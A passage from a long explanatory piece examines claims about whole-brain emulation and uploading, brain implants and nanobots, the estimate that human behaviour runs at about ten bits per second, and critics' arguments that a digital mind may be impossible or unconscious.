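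Andregg also said the fly had "91% behavior accuracy", without explaining what that measured. The Verge's reporter, who had studied animal behaviour for a master's degree, could not work it out. Such percentages can make a model look better than it is. In the feeding test by Shiu and colleagues, the model was right about 101 of the 106 types of neuron, or 95 percent, but answering "no" for every type would have scored 87 percent, because few types cause feeding movements. The better evidence for the model was that nearly all the types it predicted would cause these movements did so. That result dates from 2024, before Eon added a body.

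Andregg's main defence, which he gave to The Verge, was that there are different levels of uploading. A co-founder who now advises Eon called the fly a partial upload, and argued that it was impressive for such a simple model to work at all. If the wiring had produced nothing like fly behaviour, that would have suggested that a connectome leaves out something essential. Zeleznikow-Johnston replied that by that standard, the Shiu model was already a partial upload before Eon worked on it, and so was any other model that uses anatomical wiring.

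It makes sense to treat emulation as a matter of degree. The Shiu model covers just over 90 percent of the neurons in the fly's brain, which is barely enough for Zanichelli and colleagues to count it as a whole brain emulation, provided it reproduces the right causes, even inaccurately. An upload has to preserve what one individual had learned, and Eon did not test whether its model kept anything the original fly knew. Eon could therefore have defended the claim of "a crude emulation of most of a fly's brain", but not "a real uploaded animal".

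Eon's next target is a mouse, which the company reportedly hoped to emulate within about two years. That deadline has not passed, and Eon had not announced a result by early December 2026. Nobody has the brain map that such an emulation would need. The McGovern Institute expects mapping a mouse brain to take another 10 to 15 years. Schons's more hopeful estimate is about five years, which is still later than Eon's deadline.

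The male fly connectome includes the nerve cord, which brings a better simulated fly closer. Within days of its publication in September 2026, hobbyists were posting videos in which it seemed to play Doom, Minecraft and the rhythm game Beat Saber. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (2026), Mineault looked for the code behind these videos and found that most did not show a full loop from sensation to movement. The maker of the Beat Saber fly said it had been overtrained on one song, could not play others, and made little use of what it saw. Others had trained a flexible program on top of the connectome or adjusted the connectome itself to suit the game. Mineault enjoyed the videos but wrote that getting an intact connectome to sense and act by itself was still a research problem.

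### A worm's brain in a fly's body

The digital sphinx, a virtual fly controlled by a model of a worm's brain, appeared two weeks after Eon's announcement, according to The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*. Bing Brunton and her colleagues built it as a warning, to see how wrong a brain model could be and still make a virtual fly walk convincingly. The worm has fewer neurons in total than a fly has motor neurons for its legs.

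The virtual fly had 148 sensors that measured the angles and movements of its legs and body. The team fed these signals to the worm's sensory neurons, regardless of whether each neuron normally detects touch, chemicals or something else. The team also added an artificial network that compressed the activity of the worm's motor neurons into 16 numbers and converted those into forces at 42 points in the fly's legs.

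The team trained this network by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries many actions and adjusts itself to raise its score. The score was higher the more closely the virtual legs' movements matched those recorded from real walking flies. After training, the joint angles and the coordination between the legs looked highly realistic.

The worm's simulated neurons also became active in a steady rhythm, because each step of its legs sent a signal back to them. This activity could easily be mistaken for a brain controlling a walk, so a display of flickering neurons beside a moving animal is not much better evidence than the movement itself.

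A behaviour is stronger evidence for a brain model when wrong models rarely produce it. Suppose the right model produces a lifelike walk in 95 percent of attempts and a wrong one does so in 90 percent. Seeing the walk raises the odds that the model is right by a factor of only 95/90, or about 1.06. The sugar experiment by Shiu and colleagues gave much stronger evidence. Shuffling the connection strengths almost always stopped the signal from reaching the feeding neuron, so the result favoured the real strengths over shuffled ones by about 100 to 1.

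The sphinx does not show that Eon's fly was equally meaningless. Eon did not train a new network to turn brain activity into movement, and biologists had already linked the neurons Eon used to turning, walking and grooming in real flies. Brunton's team also thinks a meaningful virtual animal is possible if modellers connect the right neurons to the right muscles and sense organs, and test the model's predictions in experiments.

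### Stanford's digital twin

Stanford University announced its Digital Brain Project on 2 November 2026. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reports that the team will train an AI model over five years on 140 hours of brain scans from each of roughly 100 people. The venture capitalist Mark Stevens, his wife Mary Stevens and the philanthropist Clara Wu Tsai are funding it, but Stanford would not say how much. Nine days after the announcement, the team was still waiting for ethics approval to recruit volunteers, according to *University launches project to develop predictive models of the brain* (Chan, 2026).

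The project will scan each person with two machines. A powerful MRI scanner locates changes in blood flow to within about a millimetre but records their timing poorly. A wearable helmet records the timing of magnetic fields from the brain's electrical currents to the millisecond but locates their sources much less precisely. In the first of ten planned rounds, volunteers will watch and listen to natural scenes, pay attention to parts of them, answer questions from memory and describe what they experienced.

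Stanford's project aims to predict how brains respond to tasks, diseases and treatments, and does not promise an upload. Daniel Yamins, a scientist on the project, told Chan that doctors might use such a model to learn where to intervene to make a diseased brain healthy. The model could do this without copying how individual neurons work, so it would be a simulation rather than an emulation.

The plan's most ambitious goal is to rival recordings from electrodes inside the brain. Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute's *Stanford Digital Brain Project* (2026) proposes that a model forced to match both kinds of scan, as well as people's behaviour, will show brain activity in finer detail than either scanner can. Showing the activity of single cells would be difficult. The Harvard sample of human cortex had about 16,000 neurons in roughly a cubic millimetre, so one MRI measurement can combine the activity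 of thousands of cells, and many different patterns of activity would give the same reading. Extra data can rule out some of these patterns, but nobody knows how many. Researchers could check the model against recordings from patients who already have electrodes in their brains for medical reasons.

An earlier Stanford project had an easier version of this problem because its builders had recordings from individual mouse neurons. Stanford's scanners cannot record individual neurons in people. *AI models of the brain could serve as 'digital twins' in research* (Bai, 2025) describes the project's model of the mouse visual cortex, which predicts how neurons respond to images. The model could also predict some of the neurons' anatomy, including their types, which suggests that a model trained on activity can learn some of the underlying structure.

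Even the term "digital twin" is disputed. Ruohan Zhang, an AI researcher quoted in the University of Warwick's *How close are we to a digital twin human brain*, says a twin must represent one specific person and keep receiving data from that person's brain. By that definition, a model trained on 100 people could become a twin if Stanford adjusted it to each individual and kept it up to date, but a general model of the human brain would not be one.

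Other researchers doubt that an accurate model would explain much. "You can’t explain one black box with another black box," the computer scientist Ellie Pavlick says in The Brown Daily Herald's *AI foundation models may revolutionize neuroscience* (2026). *Why neural foundation models work*, an essay in The Transmitter, asks whether anyone could reduce such a model to ideas as simple as Newton's laws, which explain why a person on a spinning chair spins faster when they pull in their arms. The Transmitter reports that Brunton and Mineault took up the same dispute in the Journal of Neuroscience in November 2026, and that Meta and Neuralink are among the groups building similar models. These objections matter less for Stanford's medical aims, because a doctor can use an accurate prediction without an explanation, provided the model remains accurate for patients and treatments unlike those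 in the training data.

### Telling an emulation from a display

Some of the necessary tests require little work. Builders can replace the brain model with shuffled wiring, another animal's connectome or a short script, while keeping the body and the rest of the software unchanged. If the virtual animal behaves just as well, its behaviour is not evidence for the brain model. Eon could run this test on its existing fly, and any company that announces an upload could publish the result alongside its video.

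A brain model that passes a behavioural test might still work differently from the animal's brain. Carboncopies Foundation therefore wants to compare the activity of individual neurons and small circuits, including when the animal is not performing a task. A convenient circuit to compare in flies is a ring of neurons that acts as a compass. When the fly turns, a patch of activity moves around the ring, tracking its direction. A virtual fly can reach a banana without a working compass, so modellers who train it only to find food have no particular reason to get the compass right. If its patch of activity still follows each turn as it does in a real fly, that is much better evidence that the model works like a fly's brain than reaching the banana is.

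Modellers also need to know how close a match to expect, because a living fly does not respond identically every time. They could record one fly's response to the same event many times and measure how much it varies. A very faithful emulation's responses would differ from the fly's by about as much as the fly's own responses differ from one another. To count as a copy of that individual, the emulation would also have to resemble that fly more than it resembles other flies.

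New situations are a harder test than familiar ones. Zeleznikow-Johnston compares an emulation to software that runs old Nintendo 64 games on a laptop. The software reproduces the console's logic, so a game should behave correctly even in a level the programmers never tried. The Beat Saber fly failed this kind of test when its maker gave it another song. Brain modellers could publish predictions for unfamiliar smells, obstacles and damaged neurons before anyone runs the experiments on living flies, so they cannot adjust the model afterwards.

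Critics and builders agree that the field needs common standards. Carboncopies is preparing a Brain Emulation Challenge to develop standard tests, and Eon Systems says it is drafting a framework for describing how faithful an emulation or upload is.

The most direct test of an uploading claim is whether the emulation keeps the animal's memories. In the experiment with trained flies, the modellers should not know which flies learned to approach the smell and which learned to avoid it. An emulation without those memories would be right about half the time, so it would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting all ten of ten flies right. The model behind Eon's fly would probably fail. It sets the strength of each connection by counting synapses, but flies store memories of smells largely by weakening existing synapses. Unless those synapses also disappeared, training would not change the count.

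## Could implants or nanobots merge a mind with a machine?

Kurzweil now expects a merger in the 2030s that would keep the living brain and add machines to it. Engineers would have to move signals in and out of living tissue without damaging it, and the person would have to gain something from the extra signals. The merger would not require copying anyone's memories or tracing every synapse in a dead brain.

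### A robot the size of a blood cell

Kurzweil's brain nanobots would be seven microns (thousandths of a millimetre) across, about half the width of a typical neuron's cell body. In his 2011 essay, Linden compared one to a Volkswagen Beetle trying to cross an endless multi-storey car park. The car park is full of SUVs, which represent brain cells, parked only half an inch apart. Cables that the SUVs need to work fill the gaps. They represent the proteins and sugars between brain cells, which help carry signals from one cell to the next. Linden could not see how the Beetle would get through without causing destruction along the way, even with a jet engine and a cutting laser.

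The comparison is close to scale. Half an inch is about 1/320 of the length of a Beetle, and 1/320 of the nanobot's seven microns is 22 nanometres. Most gaps between brain cells are 20 to 60 nanometres wide, so the nanobot would be more than a hundred times as wide as the gaps.

It would also need a power source and a way to escape the microglia, brain cells that attack and engulf foreign bodies. It would have to do all this without disturbing the activity it was measuring. Linden did not think these problems were unsolvable in principle, but he considered them enormous and thought the 2020s were very close.

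Kurzweil expects nanobots to reach the brain through the capillaries, and they could avoid the packed tissue by staying in the blood. But brain capillaries are also tight, mostly five to eight microns wide. Red blood cells are about eight microns wide and fold to get through the narrower capillaries. A nanobot of that size would block those capillaries if it could not fold.

The number of nanobots matters as much as their size. A sphere seven microns across has a volume of about 180 cubic microns, so 86 billion of them, one for each neuron, would take up 15 millilitres, or a tablespoon. The brain's capillaries contain about 17 millilitres of blood if their total length is 600 kilometres, a common estimate, and their average width is six microns. The nanobots would fill 90 percent of that space and stop the circulation.

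Kurzweil usually writes of billions of nanobots, which would be easier to fit in. One billion would take up about 1 percent of the capillary space. Each would then have to serve 86 neurons through the wall of a blood vessel. It might detect spikes from the nearest neurons, but it could not follow the activity at each synapse. Halving a nanobot's width would cut its volume to an eighth, but would leave even less room for sensors, a transmitter and a power supply.

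The nearest real devices are far bigger than Kurzweil's nanobot. *Distributed implantable microchips as wireless networks for neural sensing and stimulation* (Nurmikko, 2026) reviews work on silicon chips the size of a grain of sand. Each can record from neurons or stimulate them and communicate by radio, and many together could form a network in the brain. They get their power wirelessly through the skin and skull, and doing this efficiently for many scattered chips is one of the main engineering problems. A chip half a millimetre wide is about 70 times as wide as the nanobot and has roughly 360,000 times the volume. The nanobot would have only 1/5,000 of the chip's surface area for collecting power.

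### What implants do for patients

Existing brain-computer interfaces mostly use electrodes. Nautilus traces their use in people to 1998, when the neuroscientist Phil Kennedy put a single electrode into the brain of Johnny Ray, a paralysed stroke survivor. Ray learned to move a cursor and pick out letters on a screen.

Neuralink, the company Elon Musk founded in 2016, gave its first implant to Noland Arbaugh in January 2024. Arbaugh had been paralysed from the neck down for eight years and had operated his computer with a stick held in his mouth. Vance describes in *The Merge* how a surgeon removed a circle of Arbaugh's skull and a robot sewed fine threads carrying electrodes into his motor cortex, the brain region that controls movement. When Arbaugh thinks about where the cursor should go, the electrodes pick up the neural activity and software uses it to move the cursor.

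The implant has 1,024 electrodes on 64 threads. In the weeks after the operation, some threads slipped out of the tissue, leaving fewer working electrodes. Neuralink rewrote its software, and in May 2024 it reported that Arbaugh had since beaten his earlier scores. He could control a cursor at 8 bits per second, while the company's engineers managed about 10 with a mouse. (One bit is the information in a choice between two equally likely options.)

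More than 30 people had taken part in Neuralink's studies by late November 2026. That month the company announced that the FDA, the American regulator, had approved its first pivotal trial, whose results can support an application to sell a device. Silverman notes in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* that the implant is still investigational and the company did not announce how many people the trial will include or when it will end.

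University groups have done the best-known work on implants for communication. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, cite an implant from 2021 that decoded imagined handwriting at 90 characters per minute and one from 2023 that decoded attempted speech at up to 62 words per minute. Both used fewer than 300 electrodes. According to The New York Times (2024), Finnish researchers found that 168,000 volunteers typed 51 words per minute on average. The speech implant was faster, but it got about one word in four wrong when the user could draw on a large vocabulary. In 2024, a group at the University of California, Davis, reported about 97 percent accuracy for a man with ALS, a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling the muscles. He conversed at about 32 words per minute.

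### Writing into the brain

Kurzweil's forecast of virtual reality from inside the nervous system depends on sending signals into the brain, which has been less successful than reading signals from it. The greatest success has been with touch. In 2021, a team at the University of Pittsburgh connected sensors in a robotic hand to electrodes in a paralysed man's brain. He felt contact when the hand grasped an object, which substantially improved his control of the arm.

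The sensations are not natural, however. Kozai (2026), in *Aren't you worried about mind control?*, reports that one electrode may produce a buzz, the next a tapping and another a feeling of cold, and researchers find out which only by asking. Kozai, a bioengineer, compares the brain to an office building where one office normally sends another a request and gets a sensible answer because the people in both know the context. Electrical stimulation is like putting a charge on the building's wiring. The lights flicker in every connected office, so the people there can tell that something happened, but not who sent the message or what it means.

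Vision is harder still. An electrode in the visual cortex makes a person see a small spot of light, and a neighbouring electrode may produce one some distance away, but Kozai writes that the spots do not combine into a picture. Zheng and Meister report that after decades of work on eye implants, all the patients remain legally blind, and the main companies have gone out of business, leaving people with abandoned hardware.

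An eye sends signals to the brain through about a million nerve fibres. To create Kurzweil's virtual reality, a device would have to control a large share of those fibres individually, or produce the same effect further along the visual pathway. An implant with 1,000 electrodes has one for every thousand fibres from one eye, and each electrode affects many cells at once. Neuralink's *Clinical Trials* lists a trial of artificial vision as upcoming. So far the company has put a visual implant into a blind cat.

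### Ultrasound, proteins and particles

If each electrode follows one neuron, 1,000 electrodes cover one in every 86 million neurons. Several companies therefore want to replace electrodes with something that reaches more of the brain and needs less surgery.

The best-funded new company is Merge Labs, which appeared in January 2026 with $252 million from OpenAI and other investors. Its founders include Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and Mikhail Shapiro, a Caltech professor who develops ways to image and control cells with ultrasound. Core Memory's *OpenAI and Sam Altman Back A Bold New Take* describes the company's plan to use ultrasound, which passes through many centimetres of tissue, while the most ambitious electrodes go only a few millimetres deep. Merge Labs would add proteins to neurons so that the cells respond differently to ultrasound when they are active, and a device outside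 the tissue could then detect their activity.

Ultrasound without such proteins detects blood flow, which rises after neurons become active. Zhang (2026), in *Applications of functional ultrasound brain-computer interfaces in neurological diseases*, puts its spatial resolution at about 100 microns. A cube of cortex that wide contains about 16 neurons, based on the human sample that Harvard and Google mapped. That is very fine resolution for a scanner, but blood responds slowly, so the method can't separate events less than one to two seconds apart. A fast typist presses 10 to 20 keys in that time. Proteins that reveal neural activity directly could remove the delay.

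The skull is another obstacle. Mineault's *Functional ultrasound imaging from scratch* (2026) says that researchers have imaged human brain activity with ultrasound during surgery, and in a patient whose reconstructed skull included a piece that lets sound through. In June 2026, the start-up Aleph published a three-dimensional image of a living person's brain that it had taken through an intact skull. Aleph's *Ultrasound imaging of the brain* (2026) calls the image the most detailed of its kind, but it shows blood vessels, not neural activity.

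Merge Labs has not explained how it would get its proteins into the brain. The most likely way is gene therapy. Core Memory reports that no existing therapy spreads widely enough and that a dose for one adult would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars or more. The first device might also have to sit under the skull, on the membrane around the brain. Alex Blania, another founder, said the work would probably take many years and still carried a lot of scientific risk.

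In September 2026, Subsense (2026) announced that Kurzweil would be its product and vision advisor. Oreskovic (2026), in *AI visionary Ray Kurzweil is joining a Silicon Valley startup*, describes the company's plan to spray charged nanoparticles up the nose, from where they would enter the brain. Magnetic coils in a cap would then use the particles to stimulate neurons in chosen areas or to read the neurons' activity. The company has raised $27 million and is testing parts of the system, including in mice. The cap it showed at the announcement was a non-working mock-up. Chowdhry (2026), in *Subsense*, reports that the company wants to treat conditions such as Parkinson's disease first and sell a consumer device later.

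These particles are more plausible than the robots in Kurzweil's books because they are much simpler. Nanoparticles are usually defined as being under 100 nanometres wide, so the smallest would fit between brain cells, and the cap would supply the power. Linden's points about microglia and disturbing the tissue still apply. Subsense also has to show that enough particles reach the right neurons, and that a cap several centimetres away can distinguish the signal of one small group from the rest.

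| Technology | Achieved in people | Achieved in animals | Planned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electrode implants | Control of cursors and robot arms; text and speech; crude touch and spots of light | A visual implant placed in a blind cat | Useful artificial sight |
| Ultrasound | Brain activity seen through an opening or window in the skull; blood vessels seen through intact bone | Films of blood flow, first in rats in 2011 | Merge Labs' proteins that reveal what neurons are doing |
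| Nanoparticles | Nothing yet | Early experiments in mice | Subsense's cap for reading and stimulating neurons |
| Nanobots | Nothing yet | Nothing yet | Kurzweil's link between the neocortex and the cloud |

### Ten bits per second

At the Subsense event, Kurzweil said he ultimately wanted to merge the smartphone with the brain, because external devices slow people's access to AI. Musk gave much the same reason for Neuralink in 2018. "You just can't communicate through your fingers," he said. "It's just too slow." Both men assume that people think much faster than they can speak or type.

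Zheng and Meister, two Caltech biologists, tested that assumption by estimating how much information people use when they act. Their main example is a typist who copies a handwritten page at 120 words per minute. That is two words per second, or ten keystrokes if a word has five characters. If all 26 letters and the space were equally likely, each keystroke would carry 4.75 bits. But English is very predictable. Someone who has read "Once upon a tim" learns almost nothing from the next letter. On average, a character of English carries only about one bit, so the typist's rate is

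2 words per second × 5 characters per word × 1 bit per character = 10 bits per second.

Ten bits can specify one option out of 1,024. In The Transmitter's *Explaining ‘the largest unexplained number in brain science’*, Meister therefore describes the typist as choosing each second among about 1,000 possible strings of letters. Small differences in how hard the typist strikes a key do not count because they do not change the text. Expert typists rely on the predictability of English and slow down sharply when copying random characters.

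The senses take in far more information than people act on. Zheng and Meister estimate that one cone, a light-detecting cell in the eye, can transmit 270 bits per second. An eye has about 6 million cones, which together can transmit 1.6 billion bits per second. The retina compresses this signal, and the optic nerve can then carry up to 100 million bits per second. People act on roughly one bit for every 100 million that reach their senses.

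The table lists some of the other rates that Zheng and Meister collected. The rate for the speech implant comes from applying the method they used for typing to 62 words per minute.

| Activity | Bits per second |
|---|---|
| Memorising binary digits, world record | 5 |
| Typing English at 120 words per minute | 10 |
| Inspecting a Rubik's cube before solving it blindfolded | 12 |
| Memorising a shuffled deck of cards, world record | 18 |
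| Reading English | 28–45 |
| Recognising objects | 30–50 |
| Handwriting implant, 2021 | 1.5 |
| Speech implant, 2023 | About 5 |

Ten bits per second is a rough figure. The method used for typing gives 13 bits per second for speech, and another method gives 39. But an error by a factor of five or even fifty would make little difference to a 100-million-fold gap.

### Why faster fingers might not help

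Zheng and Meister argue that people take in information for a task about as slowly as they act on it. This is their reply to Musk, who believes the rate for typing is low simply because fingers are slow. In blindfolded speedcubing, for example, the player studies a scrambled cube, puts on a blindfold and solves it from memory. Tommy Cherry set a record of 12.78 seconds in 2023, including about 5.5 seconds spent studying the cube. A cube has about 2^65 possible arrangements, so he absorbed 65 bits in 5.5 seconds, or 12 bits per second, before he began turning the cube's faces.

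Looking took over 40 percent of the total time, but it would have taken only a small part if his hands had been the main limit. An interface that carried out his solution instantly would have saved at most 7.3 seconds and made him 2.3 times as fast. That would be a huge improvement in speedcubing, but far smaller than the gains Kurzweil expects from merging minds with machines.

Zheng and Meister do not know what limits a person to about 10 bits per second. Slow neurons do not explain it, since a single neuron in the cortex can transmit information at about that rate. They put more weight on the idea that people seem to handle one decision at a time. Even chess grandmasters consider possible moves one after another, although considering them all at once would be a huge advantage. Zheng and Meister predict that Musk's brain would communicate with a computer at about 10 bits per second however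 many electrodes were used, so he could just as well use a telephone.

*More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (Jiang, 2026) separates three quantities that people call bandwidth: the capacity of the device, such as its number of electrodes; the amount of neural activity that software can decode; and what the person can choose, confirm and express. Jiang, a biomedical engineer in Shanghai, expects increases in device capacity to bring large gains in the third quantity at first, then smaller and smaller ones.

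An implant can decode words that its user does not want to say. A word can become active in the brain's language areas because the user is reading it, or has considered it before rejecting it. Transmitting every such word would be fast, but it would not communicate what the user means. If the user has to approve each message, the speed of approval limits the whole system. Software that predicts the next word can reduce the number of choices. But by Zheng and Meister's measure, a word that software could have guessed carries little information, so prediction raises words per minute more than bits per second.

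Jiang is equally doubtful about loading skills into the brain. A pianist's ability depends on finger strength, the feel of the keys and correcting errors by ear, so a pattern of activity copied from one pianist's cortex would not fit another person's hands. Stimulation might speed up practice without replacing it. Jiang leaves open whether an implant could write facts or abstract ideas directly, which is closer to what Kurzweil has in mind.

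Neither paper shows by experiment that giving people more electrodes fails to make them think faster. All the rates Zheng and Meister collected come from people using their ordinary senses and muscles, or an implant that imitates them. Jiang accepts that a faster internal stream of plans or meanings might exist and calls its size an empirical question. Researchers could start to answer it by asking implant users to compose their own sentences instead of copying supplied ones, and checking whether better decoders still make them faster. If their speed levels off while the decoder has spare capacity, the limit is in the person.

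### Replies to the estimate

Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist at Case Western Reserve University, objects that the estimate omits most of what the nervous system does. He told The New York Times that adding the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk and recover from tripping would give "a vastly higher bit rate". He and Andrew Pruszynski published a formal reply, "The brain works at more than 10 bits per second", in Nature Neuroscience in 2025. But Sauerbrei called the argument "pretty airtight" for conscious tasks and memories, which Musk wants to speed up.

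Matt Angle, who runs the implant maker Paradromics, accepts the low rate too but thinks high-capacity implants are still worth building. In *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, he calculates that just describing a person's posture takes about 465 bits per second, assuming 14 groups of joints with ten positions each, updated ten times per second. He imagines a fairground game in which the player throws a ball into the left hoop when a screen shows a cat and into the right hoop when it shows a dog. Each throw conveys one bit. A paralysed player could send that bit through a very simple implant, but would miss the picture, the throw and the fun.

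Zheng and Meister had suggested that a computer could describe the scene aloud to a blind person, and that most paralysed people could control a machine by voice because they can speak. Angle agrees that such tools are useful now, but he points out that no sighted person would swap vision for a narrator, and that people want to move their own limbs rather than give orders to a robot. Angle has a commercial interest in this argument because he sells implants, but it is a good answer for patients. It supports giving people richer sensations and finer control, but does not imply that they would think any faster.

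Both sides also accept Angle's point that an implant may have to record from a great many neurons to recover a message of 10 bits per second reliably. Similarly, a speed camera needs a sharp picture to read a number plate, although the plate contains only a few characters. More electrodes can therefore reduce errors even if they don't make communication faster.

The strongest case for merger comes from connections inside the brain. The two halves of the neocortex communicate through about 200 million nerve fibres. At Zheng and Meister's figure of 10 bits per second for a cortical neuron, those fibres could carry up to 2 billion bits per second. Kurzweil wants to add artificial layers to the neocortex, which would exchange signals with the rest of it as the two halves do with each other. The limit on what a whole person can express does not apply to these internal signals. Extra layers might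 improve each decision without increasing the number of decisions per second.

Zheng and Meister's argument is therefore much stronger against Musk's faster keyboard than against Kurzweil's larger neocortex. But the larger neocortex would need something like those 200 million fibres, and the implants of 2026 have about a thousand electrodes. It would also need signals that the brain can interpret. The two halves of a brain develop together from before birth, whereas an adult would have to learn to use an artificial addition. Angle hopes that engineers can find areas where the brain already represents the world in a compressed form, because stimulating them might produce a rich experience with much less data. Nobody has found an area where this works, and the buzzes and isolated spots of light that Kozai's patients perceive are far from a rich experience.

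### Restoring, controlling and extending

The best evidence for implants comes from restoring abilities that patients have lost. Implants have enabled people who could not talk to produce speech, and people who could not move to control robot arms. Doctors also use implanted electrodes to treat Parkinson's disease and epilepsy, without decoding any thoughts. None of these uses requires an implant to outperform a healthy body.

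An implant makes sense for controlling a computer if the alternative is a stick held in the mouth, but a healthy person has better options. Even Arbaugh's 8 bits per second was below what Neuralink's engineers achieved with a mouse, which requires no surgery. Brain-computer interfaces that avoid surgery are much slower. In *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse*, headset users managed 0.3 to 0.5 bits per second, compared with roughly 5 to 6 with a mouse.

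Sumner Norman, a co-founder of Merge Labs, told Core Memory that restoration and augmentation "live on a continuum", and that the technologies restoring functions today will eventually create new ones. The hardware may well carry over to augmentation, but the results are less likely to, because an implant that restores speech can use brain areas that already control speech, whereas a new ability has no such areas.

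The best evidence so far that an implant can extend cognition comes from studies of memory. Researchers at Wake Forest Baptist Medical Center and elsewhere stimulated the hippocampus through implanted electrodes and, according to Nautilus, improved short- and long-term memory by 36 percent on average. The volunteers were epilepsy patients who already had electrodes implanted for medical reasons. Epilepsy often impairs memory, so the stimulation may have partly restored lost memory function. Stimulation through the scalp has also improved memory in some studies, but only temporarily. Attempts to improve decision-making without surgery have been unimpressive because the signals are so noisy.

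The brain would have plenty of room for a better memory. Zheng and Meister calculate that someone who learned 10 bits every second for a hundred years, without sleeping, would take in less than 4 gigabytes, while the brain's synapses could hold up to about 50 terabytes. If both figures are roughly right, people remember so little because information enters slowly, and a device that wrote memories directly could help them remember much more. To build one, engineers would need to know how a particular person's brain stores a fact. The hippocampal experiments did not require that knowledge, because they only helped people remember things they had seen themselves.

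## Do the critics think a mind in a machine is impossible, or only distant?

Linden and the neuroscientist Miguel Nicolelis both reject Kurzweil's forecasts of uploading, but they disagree about whether it is possible. Linden accepts that the mind resides in the nervous system and disputes only how soon anyone could copy it. Nicolelis, known for his work on brain-machine interfaces at Duke University, thinks nobody ever will. "The brain is not computable and no engineering can reproduce it," he says in Genetic Literacy Project's *The brain is not computable* (2013), where he also calls the Singularity "a bunch of hot air".

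Most of the critics are closer to Linden's view. Allen and Greaves argued about what was likely by 2045, and most emulation researchers argue about cost and difficulty. According to the journalist Kathleen Miles, Winfried Denk, a German neuroscientist who invented a brain-mapping technique, thought in 2015 that engineers might be able to make a digital replica of a person's mind in roughly 40 years. That is nearly two decades later than Kurzweil's date for uploading, but Denk still considered uploading possible.

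Critics who reject Kurzweil's date of 2045 may doubt that a computer could ever carry a mind, or they may only expect it to take longer. A low probability for 2045 does not show which view they hold. One critic may be certain that uploading is possible but give it a 2 percent chance of arriving by then. Another may reach the same 2 percent by giving uploading a 4 percent chance of being possible at all and, if it is possible, a 50 percent chance of arriving by 2045. A cheap, complete map of a mouse brain should make the first critic much more optimistic, but it would hardly affect the second critic's main doubt.

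For uploading to give Kurzweil what he wants, the computer has to reproduce how a person thinks and acts, the result has to be conscious, and it has to be the same person. Nicolelis disputes that a computer could reproduce a person's behaviour. The neuroscientist Anil Seth mainly doubts that a digital copy would be conscious, however closely its behaviour matched the person's. Philosophers also worry that a conscious copy could mistakenly believe it was the original person.

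### The claim that no computer can simulate a brain

In *The Relativistic Brain* (2015), Nicolelis and the mathematician Ronald Cicurel argue that no Turing machine will ever simulate the human brain. A Turing machine is an idealised computer that manipulates symbols by following a finite set of rules. Given enough memory and time, an ordinary digital computer can do anything a Turing machine can. But no such machine can solve certain problems, such as determining for every program whether it will eventually stop.

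Nicolelis told Miles that people misapply the Church-Turing thesis, which says that a Turing machine can do any calculation that a person could do by following fixed rules. He is right that the thesis is about calculation, not physical systems such as brains, so it does not prove that a computer can simulate a brain. But it does not prove that simulation is impossible either. To prove that, he and Cicurel still have to find something in the brain that no computer can calculate, and show that it affects what people think or do.

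One of Nicolelis's arguments is that the brain is the product of a long series of random evolutionary events that would never happen the same way again, and that people cannot reverse-engineer something they did not build. But copying the brain requires only the result of those events, so this would be a good objection only to a plan to evolve the brain a second time. In 2010 Craig Venter's team did not have to repeat a bacterium's evolution to copy its genome. They built the genome from a computer record of its sequence, with small changes, and used it to run a living cell.

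Nicolelis also argues that people are unpredictable. Miles pointed out that people know how to create the internet and the stock market, although nobody can predict them. Nicolelis replied that someone can create a Google but cannot predict what he will search for tomorrow. But a system can be unpredictable in practice and still follow rules that a computer can run. For example, a pocket calculator can take a number *x* between 0 and 1, replace it with 4*x*(1 − *x*), and repeat. After thirteen steps, starting from 0.3 gives about 0.99 and starting from 0.3001 gives about 0.50, so a measurement error of one ten-thousandth would make the forecast badly wrong. An upload only has to search as Nicolelis plausibly might, not predict his next search, since a slightly different morning could change his own choice.

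Nicolelis's last argument relies on the logician Kurt Gödel's proof that any consistent set of formal rules rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. Nicolelis concludes that mathematicians need intuition, which he says no computer will produce. But nobody has shown that human mathematicians escape the limit Gödel found. Nicolelis also expected writing by computers to lack metaphors, irony and second meanings, all of which language models now produce. These models do not simulate brains, so this does not refute his main claim, but it is a reason to distrust his judgment of what computers cannot do.

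Seth suggests more specific things a computer might miss, including continuous electromagnetic fields, the fine timing of signals and chemicals that diffuse freely through tissue. A digital computer can only approximate quantities that vary continuously. But neurons are noisy, so an approximation with errors much smaller than the noise might be good enough. Nicolelis and Cicurel put forward 23 scientific predictions as tests of their theory, according to Danaylov (2015) in *Miguel Nicolelis and Ronald Cicurel*.

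Even if they are right, people could connect their brains to machines. Nicolelis expects this to become more common. He developed a brain-controlled exoskeleton that let a paraplegic man take the opening kick at the 2014 World Cup.

### Could a copy behave normally and feel nothing?

Seth, who directs a centre for consciousness research at the University of Sussex, argues in *The Mythology Of Conscious AI* (2026) that consciousness is more likely a property of life than of computation. He makes the case more fully in a 2025 journal paper, *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*. He defines intelligence as what a system can do, and calls a system conscious if being that system feels like something. A computer could therefore become very intelligent without feeling anything.

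Seth mainly disputes computational functionalism, the view that running the right computation is enough to produce consciousness. A computer can play chess by simulating it, but a simulated rainstorm doesn't get anything wet. He argues that a simulated brain is guaranteed to be conscious only if computation is sufficient for consciousness, which is what functionalists need to show.

He doubts that anyone can separate the brain's computations from its biology as programmers separate software from hardware. Some of a neuron's spikes appear to protect it from a build-up of damaging chemicals, so the same spike may both carry a signal and help keep the cell alive. Nitric oxide, which neurons use for signalling, passes straight through cell membranes, so an artificial neuron would have to detect it at an enormous number of places.

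Seth also draws on the idea of "mortal computation", which the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton introduced. The same program can run on many computers because each machine uses energy to keep its ones and zeros exact. Seth thinks brains use too little energy to work this way. If they compute at all, their computations probably depend on the particular tissue that performs them and end when it dies. This is a good reason to think that minds did not evolve to be portable, but a weaker reason to think that a digital machine could not do the same job using more energy. Seth replies that the machine would perform a different computation and might not match the original exactly.

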